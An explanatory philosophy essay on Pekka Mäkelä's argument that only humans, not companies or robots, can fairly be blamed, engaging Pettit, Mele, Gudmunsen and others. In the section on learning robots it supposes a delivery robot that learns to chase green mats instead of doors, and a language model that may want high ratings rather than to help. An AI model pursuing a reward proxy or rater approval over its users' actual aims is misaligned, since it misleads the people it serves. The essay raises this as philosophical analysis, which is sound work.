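# Pekka Mäkelä on the moral responsibility of groups, robots and mixed human-machine teams

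## Who Pekka Mäkelä is and what he means by moral responsibility

Pekka Mäkelä is a philosopher at the University of Helsinki who writes about blame in cases where no single person did the harm, such as when a company pollutes a bay, a committee makes a disastrous decision, or a robot injures a bystander. He accepts that groups exist and even that they act, but he thinks it is fair to blame only human beings, individually or together. He has since argued for a similar conclusion about robots and about teams of people and machines. Several well-known philosophers disagree with him about groups, holding that an organized group can deserve blame in its own right, whatever one thinks of its members.

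Mäkelä trained under Raimo Tuomela, a Helsinki philosopher known for his theory of how people think and act as a group. He became Tuomela's research assistant in 1996, according to the University of Helsinki's *Curriculum Vitae* for him, and Tuomela later supervised his doctorate. The dissertation, *Collective Responsibility: Against Collectivism* (2013), collects four articles from 2000 to 2007, one written with Tuomela and another with the philosopher Seumas Miller. The official opponent at the defence was David Copp, one of the philosophers Mäkelä was arguing against, who thinks we can rightly blame a group when it would be a mistake to blame any of its members. Mäkelä's work on machines grew out of a long collaboration with Raul Hakli, a philosopher who also has a degree in computer science. The two lead RADAR, a Helsinki research group on robots and the ethics of AI that dates from 2019.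 According to RADAR's *People* page, Hakli spent 2013 to 2015 in Aarhus applying theories of group action to social robots, and took up the subject with Mäkelä when he returned. The group's *Research* page lists among its current projects a Nordic workshop series, begun in August 2026, on how human responsibility can stay "practically meaningful" when AI systems run too fast for people to follow.

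### When blame is fair

Mäkelä counts an agent as morally responsible for something if the agent deserves praise or blame for it by some moral standard. Responsibility in this sense concerns the past, both what the agent did or failed to do and what came of it. His model case is a person who does something wrong on purpose, knowing that it is wrong, and without coercion or outside pressure. He sets aside three other uses of the word "responsible": duty, as when a lifeguard is responsible for keeping swimmers from drowning; causation, as when a storm is responsible for a broken roof; and legal responsibility, as when a court finds a firm responsible under the law.

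To explain what it takes to deserve blame, Mäkelä borrows from the philosopher R. Jay Wallace, who reworked an idea of P. F. Strawson's. In the 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", Strawson started from the emotions people have towards one another. We resent someone who hurts us out of malice and feel grateful to someone who helps us out of concern, but we don't take either attitude to a falling branch. For Strawson, to be responsible is to be a proper target of such attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out one difficulty with this view, which is that a community's habits of blaming seem to be beyond criticism if they determine who is responsible.

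According to Wallace (1994), a person is morally responsible insofar as it is fair to hold that person responsible. Holding someone responsible means being prone to resentment or indignation (or guilt, in one's own case) when that person breaks a moral obligation. In a review of Wallace's book, the philosopher John Martin Fischer (1996) explains that it is enough to believe the emotion would be appropriate if the person did wrong, even if one doesn't actually feel it.

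People often blame companies, governments and football clubs, and some defenders of group responsibility treat this as evidence that groups can be responsible. Deborah Tollefsen argues that we cannot explain away our anger at groups as anger at their members, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) reports. Wallace's test is useful to Mäkelä because it lets him accept that the anger is real and aimed at the group, and still ask whether it is fair. He adds that his arguments would hold under other theories too, because they rest on requirements of agency that every account of moral responsibility shares. That seems right for what he says about control, but it is less clear that the complaint of unfairness would matter much in a theory that gave fairness no special place.

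### Knowledge, control and the difference between an excuse and an exemption

Philosophers since Aristotle have put two conditions on moral responsibility: the agent must know what he or she is doing, and must be in control of doing it. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a button on a gym wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing, and it seems wrong to blame him for her injury. Ignorance is not always an excuse, however. If John had walked past a sign saying that the button starts the treadmill, most philosophers would say that he was to blame for his ignorance, and so perhaps for the injury too. John would not meet the control condition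 if somebody grabbed his hand and pushed it against the button.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what control is. On the traditional view, several courses of action must really be open to the agent, and the agent, rather than chance or some outside force, must settle which one to take. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible even when they had no alternative, and that claim has been central to the debate about free will ever since. Mäkelä does not take a side in this debate. He relies on a requirement that he finds in every account of moral agency he knows: the agent must determine and control the action, and the action must be the agent's own.

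When John mistakes the button for a light switch, he has an excuse, though he is still the sort of person others can blame for things. Suppose instead that a three-year-old presses the button deliberately, thinking it would be funny to see Mary fall over. The child doesn't have John's excuse, since it meant to do what it did and may have foreseen much of the result. It would still be unfair to blame the child as one would blame John, because a three-year-old lacks the capacities that responsibility requires. Philosophers call this an exemption. Unlike an excuse, which covers one action, an exemption covers everything the agent does while it lacks those capacities. Besides extreme youth, Mäkelä gives mental illness, psychopathy and the effects of systematic conditioning as examples.

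Wallace calls these capacities the powers of reflective self-control. They are the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to govern one's behaviour by them. Fischer doubted that having these powers was enough for responsibility. In his example, someone electronically implants a new value in a man's brain, along with a short-lived disinclination to think about it, and the man then does something wrong because of that value. On Wallace's theory, the man has no excuse, because he chose to do wrong, and no exemption, because his general powers of reflection are undamaged. Yet Fischer would not hold him responsible, because of how he came by the value. Wallace replied that such cases must involve a temporary disabling of the man's self-control, but Fischer had built the example so that they need not. The objection bears on Mäkelä's later work because the argument about robots that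 he and Hakli developed also depends on an agent's history.

### Agents that nobody should blame

The three-year-old also illustrates the distinction between agents and moral agents, on which nearly everything in Mäkelä's work depends. Following the philosopher Alfred Mele, he counts anything that acts as an agent while it is acting, so even a dog can be an agent. But nobody seriously holds dogs morally responsible. A morally responsible being must therefore be a moral agent, one that can have moral obligations and bear moral responsibility. Mäkelä admits that this definition is almost empty by itself. Its content comes from the capacities a moral agent needs, which are acting freely, understanding reasons for and against an action, and carrying out its intentions in a controlled way.

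As Mäkelä reconstructs it, the usual argument for blaming groups is that moral responsibility requires agency, and some groups are agents because they have beliefs, form intentions and act on them, so some groups can be morally responsible. Earlier critics mostly denied that groups are agents. Max Weber and H. D. Lewis both rejected collective responsibility, Weber because he thought groups cannot think or form intentions as groups. Mäkelä accepts that some groups are agents, at least for the sake of argument, but objects to the inference that they can therefore be morally responsible. A company could be an agent without being morally responsible, since dogs and toddlers are agents too. In the introduction to the dissertation, he writes that children and mentally ill people are agents, but that it is unfair to them to hold them morally responsible, and "maybe something analogous holds for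 collective agents?"

He puts this as a question, and the comparison with children has limits. Small children are exempt largely because they do not yet understand moral reasons. A company's board may understand them well, and Hakli and Mäkelä remark in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) that groups resemble adult human beings specifically in the features related to rationality. So if a company is exempt, it must be for a different reason. The reason Mäkelä gave in 2007 is that a group's members still control its aims and actions. Whether a company deserves the exemption depends entirely on that argument.

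### Collectivism and individualism

Mäkelä illustrates the dispute between collectivism and individualism with a sports club that drops to a lower division. Its supporters say, "The club as a whole is to blame." Collectivism is the view that some groups are morally responsible in their own right, whether or not any member is, so a collectivist can accept this claim literally. The collectivist may also blame the players and directors, but that is a separate judgment, and it could turn out that none of them is to blame. Individualism is the view that only individual people bear moral responsibility, alone or jointly with others, so an individualist takes the claim as a loose way of talking about people. Perhaps one director is to blame for selling the best player to pay off a debt, or perhaps the players are jointly to blame because the whole squad stopped trying.

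The strictest individualists say that a group is responsible for something only if every member is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* traces the disagreement over collective responsibility to a deeper one, over whether facts about individual people can explain everything that groups do. Mäkelä calls his own individualism "rather weak" because it leaves room for a range of collective entities. On his view, the club exists, and it may have aims and act on them. He also accepts talk of collective responsibility, which he takes to mean that each member is individually responsible for what they did together, but jointly with the others. If the squad stopped trying, each player shares the blame for the lost season with the rest, even though no single player lost it alone.

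This makes him harder to refute than a cruder individualist, who thinks that a group simply is its present members. David Cooper, an early defender of group responsibility, pointed out that a club can outlive any particular set of members, so we cannot deduce statements about particular people from statements about the club. This counts against the cruder view, but Mäkelä can accept it because it does not settle whether it is fair to blame the club.

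In a later paper, *Group Agents and Their Responsibility*, Tuomela and Mäkelä (2016) write that a well-functioning group can be "fit for responsibility" and that both the group and its members generally bear it. But they deny that groups can be responsible in the sense in which individuals are, and they analyse a group's responsibility through what its members jointly think and do. They also draw on a thinner notion of responsibility, on which a fault belongs to an agent if the action expresses the agent's values. Philosophers often separate this notion, attributability, from accountability, which involves demands and blame, and therefore fairness. If one keeps the two apart, the 2016 paper is compatible with the dissertation, because an action can express a company's values without its being fair to blame the company as one would blame a person. Still, the wording of the 2016 paper, which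 Mäkelä wrote with Tuomela, is friendlier to groups than one would expect from a book with "Against Collectivism" on its cover.

Collectivists also have a practical argument, which starts from what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which blame seems due although nobody meets the conditions for deserving it. Such a gap can arise when many people each contribute to a disaster that none of them could foresee. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä 2019) describes another case, in which a machine that learns from data acts in ways that its makers and users could neither predict nor control. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) counts collectivism's ability to close some of these gaps in its favour, because the group itself may be to blame even when its members do not meet the conditions. Mäkelä has ruled that answer out, so when a company does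 harm, he has to either find people who deserve the blame or accept that nobody does.

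## A company that causes harm: why Mäkelä blames its members and not the company

Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher who developed much of the current theory of group agents with Christian List, thinks it can be as fair to blame a suitably organized company for what it does as to blame any human being. In *Collective agents and moral responsibility*, Mäkelä (2007) argued mainly against Pettit, but he thought his objections would also apply to other collectivists because they rested on premises that most collectivists accept.

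### The discursive dilemma

Pettit's case rests on a puzzle about voting that philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Collins and de Haan (2023), in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, give an example in which a factory committee votes on three changes: cutting the hours of the safety engineers, putting off maintenance of the machines, and increasing output. Any two of these would leave the workers safe enough, but all three together would not. The company's rules tell the committee to vote on each change separately and to do whatever follows from the results. With three members, the votes could go like this:

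| | Cut engineers' hours | Put off maintenance | Increase output | Do all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes |

Every change passes, so the company makes all three, though every member opposes making them together. Several workers die in an accident. The committee could have voted on the whole package and rejected it unanimously, but then the company would have approved each change while refusing to make them all, which is inconsistent. To stay consistent, a group must therefore sometimes take a position that its members reject.

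Pettit infers that such a group has a mind of its own, one "starkly discontinuous with the mentality of their members". The members' views of the package don't determine the company's view of it. If all three members had opposed every change, they would still have opposed the package, but the company would have opposed it too. However, anyone who knows the voting rule and how each member voted on each change can work out what the company will do. Pettit doesn't have to deny this, but Mäkelä can use it to argue against him.

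Mäkelä reports three conditions from Pettit that together make it right to hold an agent responsible for a choice. The agent is autonomous and the choice involves doing something good or bad, right or wrong (value relevance); the agent has the understanding and evidence to judge how good or bad the options are (value judgment); and it has enough control to choose based on those judgments (value sensitivity). The company that owns the factory seems to meet these conditions. Lives depended on its choice, it had people who understood the risks, and it could have decided otherwise. If no member wanted the result, it is natural to blame the company.

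Mäkelä accepts Pettit's conditions for the sake of argument but denies that a company can meet them, because he argues that it lacks autonomy and control. List and Pettit left out the word "autonomous" when they restated the conditions in 2011, but kept the requirement of control, so at least his argument about control applies unchanged to the later version.

### The argument of 2007

Mäkelä grants that the company is an agent and asks whether it would be fair to blame it. *The collective fallacy* (2013) supports him by arguing that a group of moral agents can act intentionally as a group without the group itself being a moral agent. Hakli and Mäkelä later restated the 2007 argument in two parts, one about the company's values and the other about its actions.

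People set up a company for a purpose, such as making money by selling phones, and that purpose becomes the core of the company's values. They also give the company a procedure for making decisions. Insofar as the company can reflect critically on what it wants, it does so through this procedure and from the point of view of that purpose. A saleswoman who comes to doubt that money matters can take up nursing, but when the directors of a phone company discuss what it should do next, they are normally discussing how to sell phones. The members therefore control both the company's values and its means of questioning them, which on Mäkelä's view undermines its autonomy.

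Pettit could reply that no member wanted the factory to become dangerous, so the members can hardly control the company's views. Mäkelä answers that the members had good reason to want a company whose views could differ from theirs. A company that followed the majority on every question would eventually contradict itself, and nobody could rely on it. The members chose a design that allows this split, so they control the company even when it holds views that none of them holds.

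This argument is only partly convincing. The members chose a rule for reaching decisions, but they didn't thereby choose every decision it produces. The organizers of a lottery, for example, control how it works but not who wins. But Mäkelä is right that a split between the company's decision and its members' views is poor evidence of autonomy. If the company disagrees with all its members only because they set it up to follow a certain rule, it hasn't acquired values of its own.

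The argument about actions starts from the assumptions that people keep control of their own actions when they join a company, and that a company can act only through the intentional actions of its members. The factory puts off its maintenance when a manager tells the mechanics to leave the machines alone and they do so. They all know what they are doing and could stop if they saw a reason to. Everything the company does consists of actions like these. A robot is different, since it can at some point start to act without continuous human control. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that even when a company does exactly what it judges best, the ultimate responsibility seems to lie with its members.

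A company is therefore a dependent and subordinate agent, and it would be unfair to blame it in its own right. Mäkelä means unfair to the company, whereas the more familiar complaint is that junior staff suffer when people punish their employer. Worrying about unfairness to a company is rather odd, since it presumably has no feelings to hurt. But the argument could avoid this oddity if "unfair" meant only that blame presupposes a kind of control the company never had.

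### Purposes that nobody present chose

The argument works best for a company whose founders still run it. Someone who joins an old oil company did not choose its purpose and may have no way of changing it. Collins and de Haan point out that such a company has contracts to honour, money tied up in infrastructure and specialized staff to employ, so turning it into something else may be practically impossible for some time. In their version of the factory case, an outside administrator has just imposed the voting rule on a company that had put safety first for many years, so the members did not design the split between the company's views and their own.

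Another of their examples is a clothing company that pays its workers fairly until the owners decide, as private individuals, to sell shares to the public. The company acquires a legal duty to maximize profit for the new shareholders and ends up relying on sweatshops. The original owners may have needed the money, and the new shareholders did not write the law. Each manager may have made a small cut without knowing where the cuts would lead. Collins and de Haan think the company can be to blame in cases like these, even though other people imposed its purpose or procedures on it.

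Their first reason is that people already hold such organizations responsible, and philosophers should reject such an entrenched practice only as a last resort. This won't persuade Mäkelä, who thinks the practice may be unfair. Their second, better reason is that if we excuse a company because of where its values came from, we may also have to excuse everyone whose character is a matter of bad luck. Most people get their first values from their parents, and nobody thinks this exempts them from responsibility for life. So Mäkelä can't excuse a company just because somebody else gave it its purpose. His argument also requires the members to keep controlling it, which is doubtful when they inherited it.

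Kendy Hess's *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)* (2014), which cites Mäkelä's 2007 article, takes a similar point much further. List (2023), in *Do group agents have free will?*, calls it the most extensive defence of corporate free will he knows. Hess is answering the objection that corporations are puppets controlled by others. On Hess's account, a company's beliefs and desires develop from what its members do, whatever those members prefer. Several departments may each settle a small part of a question and together commit the company to a policy that nobody proposed. Employees then act on such commitments, sometimes without knowing it, in the sense that they would have acted differently if the company had not had them. New chief executives usually change a company gradually, and only after a lot of negotiation over its existing commitments. Hess compares forcing a new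 belief on a company against those commitments to brainwashing, and would not count the belief as the company's own. Otherwise the company acts from its own motives and in response to reasons, which for Hess makes it free and morally responsible.

This is a serious problem for what Mäkelä says about values. If nobody designed a company's values, and nobody now in the company can easily change them, it is hard to maintain that they belong to the members. Hess's account is less of a problem for Mäkelä's argument about actions. An employee who dumps waste because the company has always dumped it could still refuse, and Hess agrees that members may be responsible for their own contributions. The remaining dispute is whether two agents can control the same action, the employee by doing it and the company by being the reason the employee does it. Mäkelä seems to think that the company's control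 is too derivative to justify blame. He may be right, but he would need to show this without relying on the claim that the members designed the company.

One could also drop the demand that a group have all the capacities of a moral agent before it can be blamed. In *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*, Knudsen observes that people resent groups that lack one or more of these capacities, and thinks that most theories allow for too few kinds of responsible group. Perhaps companies are like people with some forms of dementia, whom we can fairly hold responsible in some ways but not in others. But we expect less of people whose capacities are impaired, so the comparison suggests expecting less of a mining corporation than of the villagers who live below its dam, which few of us would want to do. Mäkelä exempts the corporation altogether, which may sound worse, but he can still expect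 a great deal of its directors, and his argument is compatible with a court fining the corporation.

### Whom to blame instead

Mäkelä instead holds the members jointly responsible, a view he defended with Seumas Miller in a 2005 article. In the factory example, each committee member is responsible for the accident itself, not merely for having voted for two of the changes.

The factory case fits Mäkelä's view better than it first appears to. Each change passed by one vote, and the accident needed all three changes, so any member could have prevented it by voting against either of the changes he or she supported. If the members opposed the package because it was dangerous, they could also have seen from the results that all three changes had passed, and objected before anyone got hurt. Collins and de Haan suppose that no member intended the decision, but people can be to blame for things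 they did not intend. The view is harder to apply to a larger committee. If thirty people split twenty to ten on each change, no single member could have prevented the accident by switching a vote, so Mäkelä has to rely on the idea that they are responsible together.

Margaret Gilbert also starts from people acting together, but reaches a collectivist conclusion. She holds that people who jointly commit themselves to doing something "as a body" form what she calls a plural subject. In *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility*, she reads the sentence "We did something horrible" as a statement about what the members did together, which need not be true of each of them. Mäkelä's 2000 article, the earliest in the dissertation, criticizes her theory. He argued that joint commitment does not support the claim that a group can be a moral agent independently of its members,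 and that her account of responsibility has counterintuitive consequences. Three people can carry a piano upstairs together although none of them carries it alone, so one can accept Gilbert's reading of the sentence and still ask why it requires a further subject to blame.

In 2002 Mäkelä and Tuomela tried to state exactly when a group is to blame, using only what its members jointly think and do in their roles. Tuomela and Mäkelä gave a later version of this analysis in 2016. A group is to blame for an outcome, by some moral standard, if it ought to have brought about something incompatible with that outcome, its members knew or should have known this, and the group is connected to the outcome in one of several ways. It may have brought the outcome about on purpose, allowed it, foreseen it as a side effect, or failed to foresee it when it should have. It may also have made a reckless or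 negligent mistake, or failed to stop dissident members when it could have. The factory committee could be to blame for failing to foresee the accident even if none of its members had ever thought of the danger.

In a large company it is often hard to know whom to blame. According to Tuomela and Mäkelä, people say that Danske Bank misled its customers partly because they can't see who did what inside the bank. The two borrow the philosopher Kurt Baier's idea of a chain of responsibility. A mechanic has a job to do, and a supervisor has to make sure it gets done. A mechanic who fails to do it without a good excuse is to blame, and the supervisor must respond, for example with a warning or dismissal. A supervisor who doesn't respond has failed at his or her own job and must answer to the next person up. Managers are responsible for what their subordinates do, but subordinates answer to managers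 only for their own tasks. Members of a self-governing group can at least partly escape blame if they had no direct part in causing the harm and publicly dissociated themselves from it.

Sometimes tracing the blame through a company's members leads to nobody. Collins and de Haan describe a new mining corporation whose three departments each cut costs near a dam. No department's cuts are necessary or sufficient to cause a disaster, and communication inside the corporation is too slow for the departments to coordinate. The dam collapses and dozens of people die. If the corporation's designers could not have foreseen the problem either, Mäkelä has to accept that nobody is to blame. That would be an uncomfortable result, but it depends on the designers having been unable to foresee the problem. Somebody approved a mine beside a dam and somebody decided how the departments would communicate, and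 it would be surprising if none of these people should have known better.

David Copp concludes that some groups are agents over and above their members, because there are cases in which he would blame a group but none of its members. For example, a volunteer lifeboat crew might have a duty to launch during a flood while each member is busy getting his or her own family out of a flooded house. Each member has a good enough reason to stay ashore, but the crew has failed to do what it should. Tuomela and Mäkelä reply that such cases are rare. They also suggest that the members may still be collectively responsible even if the group has since broken up, which they think fits ordinary practice. This reply is weak coming from Mäkelä, who thinks that ordinary practice can be unfair. He would do better to say that nobody is to blame, since it is not obvious that there is anything to be indignant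 about if every member had an excellent reason not to launch.

### Whether the 2016 paper softens the argument

In parts of a 2016 paper with Tuomela, Mäkelä seems to retreat from the view that only a company's members are to blame. They write that BP is responsible for the oil disaster in the Gulf of Mexico even if the people whose actions caused it were not properly informed. They also suggest that a group's responsibility is irreducible, and they reject the objection that it becomes redundant once we hold the members responsible. The distinction between attributability and accountability only partly explains this apparent retreat, because their formal analysis concerns blameworthiness and not just whether an action expresses the group's values.

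Other passages are much closer to the 2007 position. Tuomela and Mäkelä say that a group is not literally an agent, and that people, usually its members, construct its mental states and attribute them to it, rather like those of a character in a play. A corporation has no body, so it can't satisfy the classical requirement that an action come from the agent's own intention and movements. When a group is responsible, its members are normally jointly responsible for the same thing. In their reply to Copp, they resist the collectivist idea that the group alone might be to blame.

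The 2016 paper softens the earlier position by allowing that a group can be morally responsible, and even blameworthy, along with its members, but it does not go as far as collectivism. Mäkelä had not abandoned the older argument, since he and Hakli restated it in their paper on robots the same year.

The BP example is awkward for the compromise. Tuomela and Mäkelä hold that the only autonomous party in such a corporation is the group of its owners, who can choose the board and, through it, everybody else. But many of BP's owners hold small stakes through pension funds and could not have known anything about the well. It seems no fairer to blame them than to blame BP. The directors and senior managers are better candidates for blame, because they knew more and could have done more, even though they are not autonomous on this account.

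## A robot with every human capacity: the argument from how it was made

Mäkelä's argument about companies depends on the fact that a company can't do anything unless some of its members act, and they could refuse. A robot has no members, and once a delivery robot has left the depot, it may choose its own route, learn from its mistakes and run somebody over without any person deciding that it should. In their 2016 work on robots, Hakli and Mäkelä therefore needed another reason for thinking it unfair to blame robots, and they based it on how robots come to have their values.

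### Why groups and not animals

Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are better compared with groups than with animals, a common starting point for philosophers who ask whether robots can be responsible. Animals differ from adult humans mainly in rationality, which responsibility seems to require, and resemble them mainly in being able to feel. Comparing a robot with a dog therefore tends to raise the question of how we should treat the robot rather than whether we can blame it. A company, like a robot, can reason about what to do, and both may have more memory and computing power than any one person. Both are also artificial, made by people for a purpose.

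Mäkelä's 2007 claims about a company's values apply fairly well to robots, because engineers give a robot its purpose much as founders give a company one. His claims about control do not, as Hakli and Mäkelä acknowledge, because a robot, unlike a group, can come to act without the people who made it. Engineers call such a robot autonomous, meaning only that it perceives, learns and acts without an operator. A driverless taxi is autonomous in this sense, although nobody thinks it governs itself by its own values. Hakli and Mäkelä ask whether any robot could do that.

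### Granting the robot everything

Philosophers who argue that robots can't be responsible usually point to a capacity that robots lack. Robert Sparrow argues that robots cannot suffer, so nobody can punish them. Raffaele Rodogno argues that grasping right and wrong requires having feelings and understanding when they are appropriate. Hakli and Mäkelä object that engineers can always promise to build the missing capacity into the next model, and that they have made such promises about nearly every capacity philosophers cite.

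Hakli and Mäkelä themselves have doubts about what robots could do. In one of their examples, a soldier's son adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to question what he is doing, gives up nearly everything he believed in, and becomes a peace activist. It is harder to imagine a robot explaining that it used to work in a factory but "got bored with it and now I am doing maths". What people find hard to imagine is weak evidence of what robots could do, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because Hakli and Mäkelä assume that the engineers eventually succeed. Their robot is conscious and has emotions, foresees the consequences of its actions, reflects critically on its values, and adopts the ones it thinks are best supported by reasons. They ask whether such a robot must be morally responsible and answer "Not necessarily!", because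 it matters how the robot acquired these capacities.

### Ann and Beth

This answer relies on a story from Alfred Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth, an equally talented colleague, has thought about her priorities for years and cares about many things more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he has psychologists work out which values make Ann so productive. Brainwashers then give Beth those values and remove any that compete with them, without either woman knowing. Beth now works as hard as Ann and loves it, and if she asks herself whether she is living well, she concludes, as Ann would, that she is.

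Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since their minds are now alike in every relevant way, the difference must lie in how they became that way. Hakli and Mäkelä infer that a robot's present capacities don't determine on their own whether it is responsible either. They think programming a robot is more like what the dean did to Beth than like the ordinary way people acquire their values.

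Harry Frankfurt would have rejected even the first step, because he thought that what matters is what we are now, not how we came to be that way. Even if Mele is right about Beth, her case differs from a new robot's, because the dean destroyed values she had worked out for herself, whereas a new robot has no earlier values to destroy. Hakli and Mäkelä address this difference with another of Mele's examples, in which a devil creates an agent that already has certain values and reasons for endorsing them. The devil does not bypass the agent's control over its own mind, because the agent had no such control at the time, but Mele still thinks that some of its values are compelled.

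Mele's account of compulsion concerns pro-attitudes, his term for the values, desires, preferences and aims that move an agent to act. A pro-attitude is practically unsheddable if the agent's psychological make-up prevents her from doing anything that would let her get rid of it or greatly weaken it. Only practically unsheddable pro-attitudes can be compelled, and an agent holds a compelled pro-attitude authentically only if she arranged the compulsion herself. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to give her a permanent disgust for cigarettes meets this condition, so the disgust can still be authentically hers, but the devil's creature does not meet it, because it arranged none of its pro-attitudes.

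The devil's creature is a much less clear case than Beth. Suppose a laboratory assembled an adult woman with Ann's values, and some years later she stole a student's research. Before blaming her, we would want to know whether she understood that this was wrong and could have stopped herself. It isn't obvious that we would also need to know who had assembled her.

Mele later discussed a similar case. An all-knowing being called Diana creates a zygote so that Ernie, the man who grows from it, will do a particular thing thirty years later after thinking it over rationally. Zacharus Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, reports that Mele expects compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do, to count Ernie as responsible. John Martin Fischer also considers Ernie responsible, but he distinguishes two versions of a story by the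 philosopher Derk Pereboom, in which neuroscientists cause a man called Plum to kill somebody. Fischer excuses Plum if they manipulate him as an adult, because what produces his behaviour isn't his own. If they programmed him at the beginning of his life, Fischer holds him responsible, since the programming overrode nothing already there. Hakli and Mäkelä are arguing as compatibilists, so they can't easily dismiss these opinions.

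### Where a learning robot gets its aims

Hakli and Mäkelä argue that the argument also applies to robots that learn, even though their makers don't choose everything they come to want. Without some initial aim, a robot would do nothing and so learn nothing. In reinforcement learning, for example, engineers write a reward function, a rule that scores what the robot does, and the robot learns to behave in ways that score highly. Hakli and Mäkelä regard this function as one of the robot's pro-attitudes. It guides what the robot learns and therefore what it later does, the robot seems unable to shed it, and it came from other agents. They conclude that this pro-attitude is compelled, which undermines the robot's responsibility for any action rooted in it.

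A robot must always have some aim in order to act, but it doesn't follow that there is one aim it must always keep. People can't act without motives either, yet the mercenary replaced almost all of his. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that a robot will only ever replace one aim to serve another it already has. That may be true, but it may well be true of the mercenary too.

It is also doubtful whether a robot wants what its reward function rewards. Hakli and Mäkelä did not test their argument on this point, but the way reinforcement learning works gives a reason to. The reward function is normally separate software that engineers run during training. It scores the robot's behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The engineers can switch the scoring off afterwards, and the robot will go on acting as it has learned to. If they reward a delivery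 robot for reaching the customer's front door, and every door in training has a green mat, the robot may learn to head for green mats. It would then deliver to the garden shed if somebody moved the mat there.

Hakli and Mäkelä say they are taking the "intentional stance", Daniel Dennett's term for explaining something's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. A desire for green mats best explains this robot's behaviour, though no engineer meant to give it that desire. A similar question arises about language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers often train them partly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. A trained model might want high ratings, want to help people, or want nothing at all, and knowing how its developers rewarded it doesn't tell us which.

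Hakli and Mäkelä could accept all this and keep a version of their argument. Mele extends his idea of compelled values to agents whose pro-attitudes others engineer before the agents have any control over their own minds, and training might count as engineering even when it goes wrong. But Hakli and Mäkelä would then have to excuse the robot because training produced its desire for green mats, not because anyone chose that desire for it. That makes the robot much more like a child, whose parents also reward some behaviour without knowing exactly what the child will learn.

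### Whether people are any different

Philosophers who defend the possibility of responsible machines have long pointed out that genes and upbringing shape people as thoroughly as programming shapes a robot. Hakli and Mäkelä accept in reply that outside factors may determine a human being's character too, and object only to a certain kind of determination. In a 2019 passage that Gudmunsen quotes, they add that people can be autonomous in a deterministic universe as long as their choices come from their own authentic goals and values.

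This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility, but as Gudmunsen points out, a critic doesn't have to think that. Frankfurt and Fischer are also compatibilists, and they still see no relevant difference between a designed agent and an ordinary person. Hakli and Mäkelä need to explain why being determined by programming rules out responsibility if being determined by childhood does not. Newborn babies have no more control over their minds than new robots do, and most people never manage to lose their desire for food or their aversion to pain.

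Hakli and Mäkelä say that their argument doesn't need the programmers to be agents, since compulsion in Mele's sense can have other sources. So they can't give the obvious answer that the robot, unlike the baby, was designed by somebody. Mele thinks that passing through a strange electrical field could take away Beth's autonomy just as the brainwashers did. If an electrical field can do this, it is hard to see why evolution couldn't.

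The mercenary's case suggests another answer. His father gave him his values, and he seems autonomous because he was able to give them up. But the ability to give up one's values is a capacity, and the robot was supposed to have every human capacity. If it can give up its values as the mercenary did, they are not compelled. If it can't, it lacks a capacity that people have, and the engineers can promise to add it to the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä turned to the robot's history to avoid that reply. To rule it out, they would have to show that no engineer could ever give a robot as much power over its values as people have over theirs, and the point about reward functions doesn't show this.

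In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), Dane Gogoshin, then a member of Hakli and Mäkelä's group RADAR, takes the comparison with people further. Gogoshin thinks that people use praise and blame to program one another. Adults reward and scold children into behaving well long before the children understand why they should, and the behaviour lasts after the rewards stop. We can't see other adults' motives, so we usually thank a man for helping an old woman across the road even if he only did it to impress his friends. Gogoshin concludes that praising and blaming someone requires only that they can follow moral rules reliably, and that a robot that could do this would be morally responsible even though its makers programmed it to behave well. Gogoshin cites Susan Wolf's point that we can praise people for being kind even if they are incapable of cruelty.

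Wolf's point is good, and it counts against the idea that nobody can be responsible for acting on an unsheddable value. The rest of Gogoshin's argument is a weaker objection to Mäkelä, who wants to know when blame is fair. Gogoshin acknowledges that there is a more demanding notion of responsibility concerned with fairness and desert, and that it might never be appropriate to actively blame a robot. On Gogoshin's account, adults who constantly break moral rules lack the capacity that makes people responsible. A robot that never steals would then be responsible and a habitual thief would not, which differs greatly from what Mäkelä means by responsibility.

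### Designers, parents and evolution

In a 2023 thesis, Gudmunsen tries to supply the difference between robots and people that Hakli and Mäkelä left out. On this account, an agent does not act autonomously if the causal source of its action is something another agent did. The causal source is, roughly, the earlier factor on which the action most reliably depends. If the engineers who built a robot nurse had wanted a robot guard instead, almost everything the robot does would be different. Parents don't have this much control over their children. They decide to have a child, but chance and evolution settle its genes, and much of what it does as an adult depends on its own decisions. There are exceptions, such as a child whom a cult indoctrinates from birth. Gudmunsen concludes that design usually undermines autonomy, but that artificial agents might avoid this if they evolved without anybody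 choosing their traits.

Gudmunsen's account explains the difference between robots and people better than anything Hakli and Mäkelä say. But it implies that Beth would still be autonomous if her new values came from an electrical field, because no other agent would be the source of what she does. Gudmunsen accepts this, though many people who sympathize with Beth will not. It is also unclear how the account applies to machines that learn. Gudmunsen thinks all present ones fail the test, but whether the delivery robot goes to the shed depends at least as much on which doors happened to be in its training as on anything the engineers decided about sheds.

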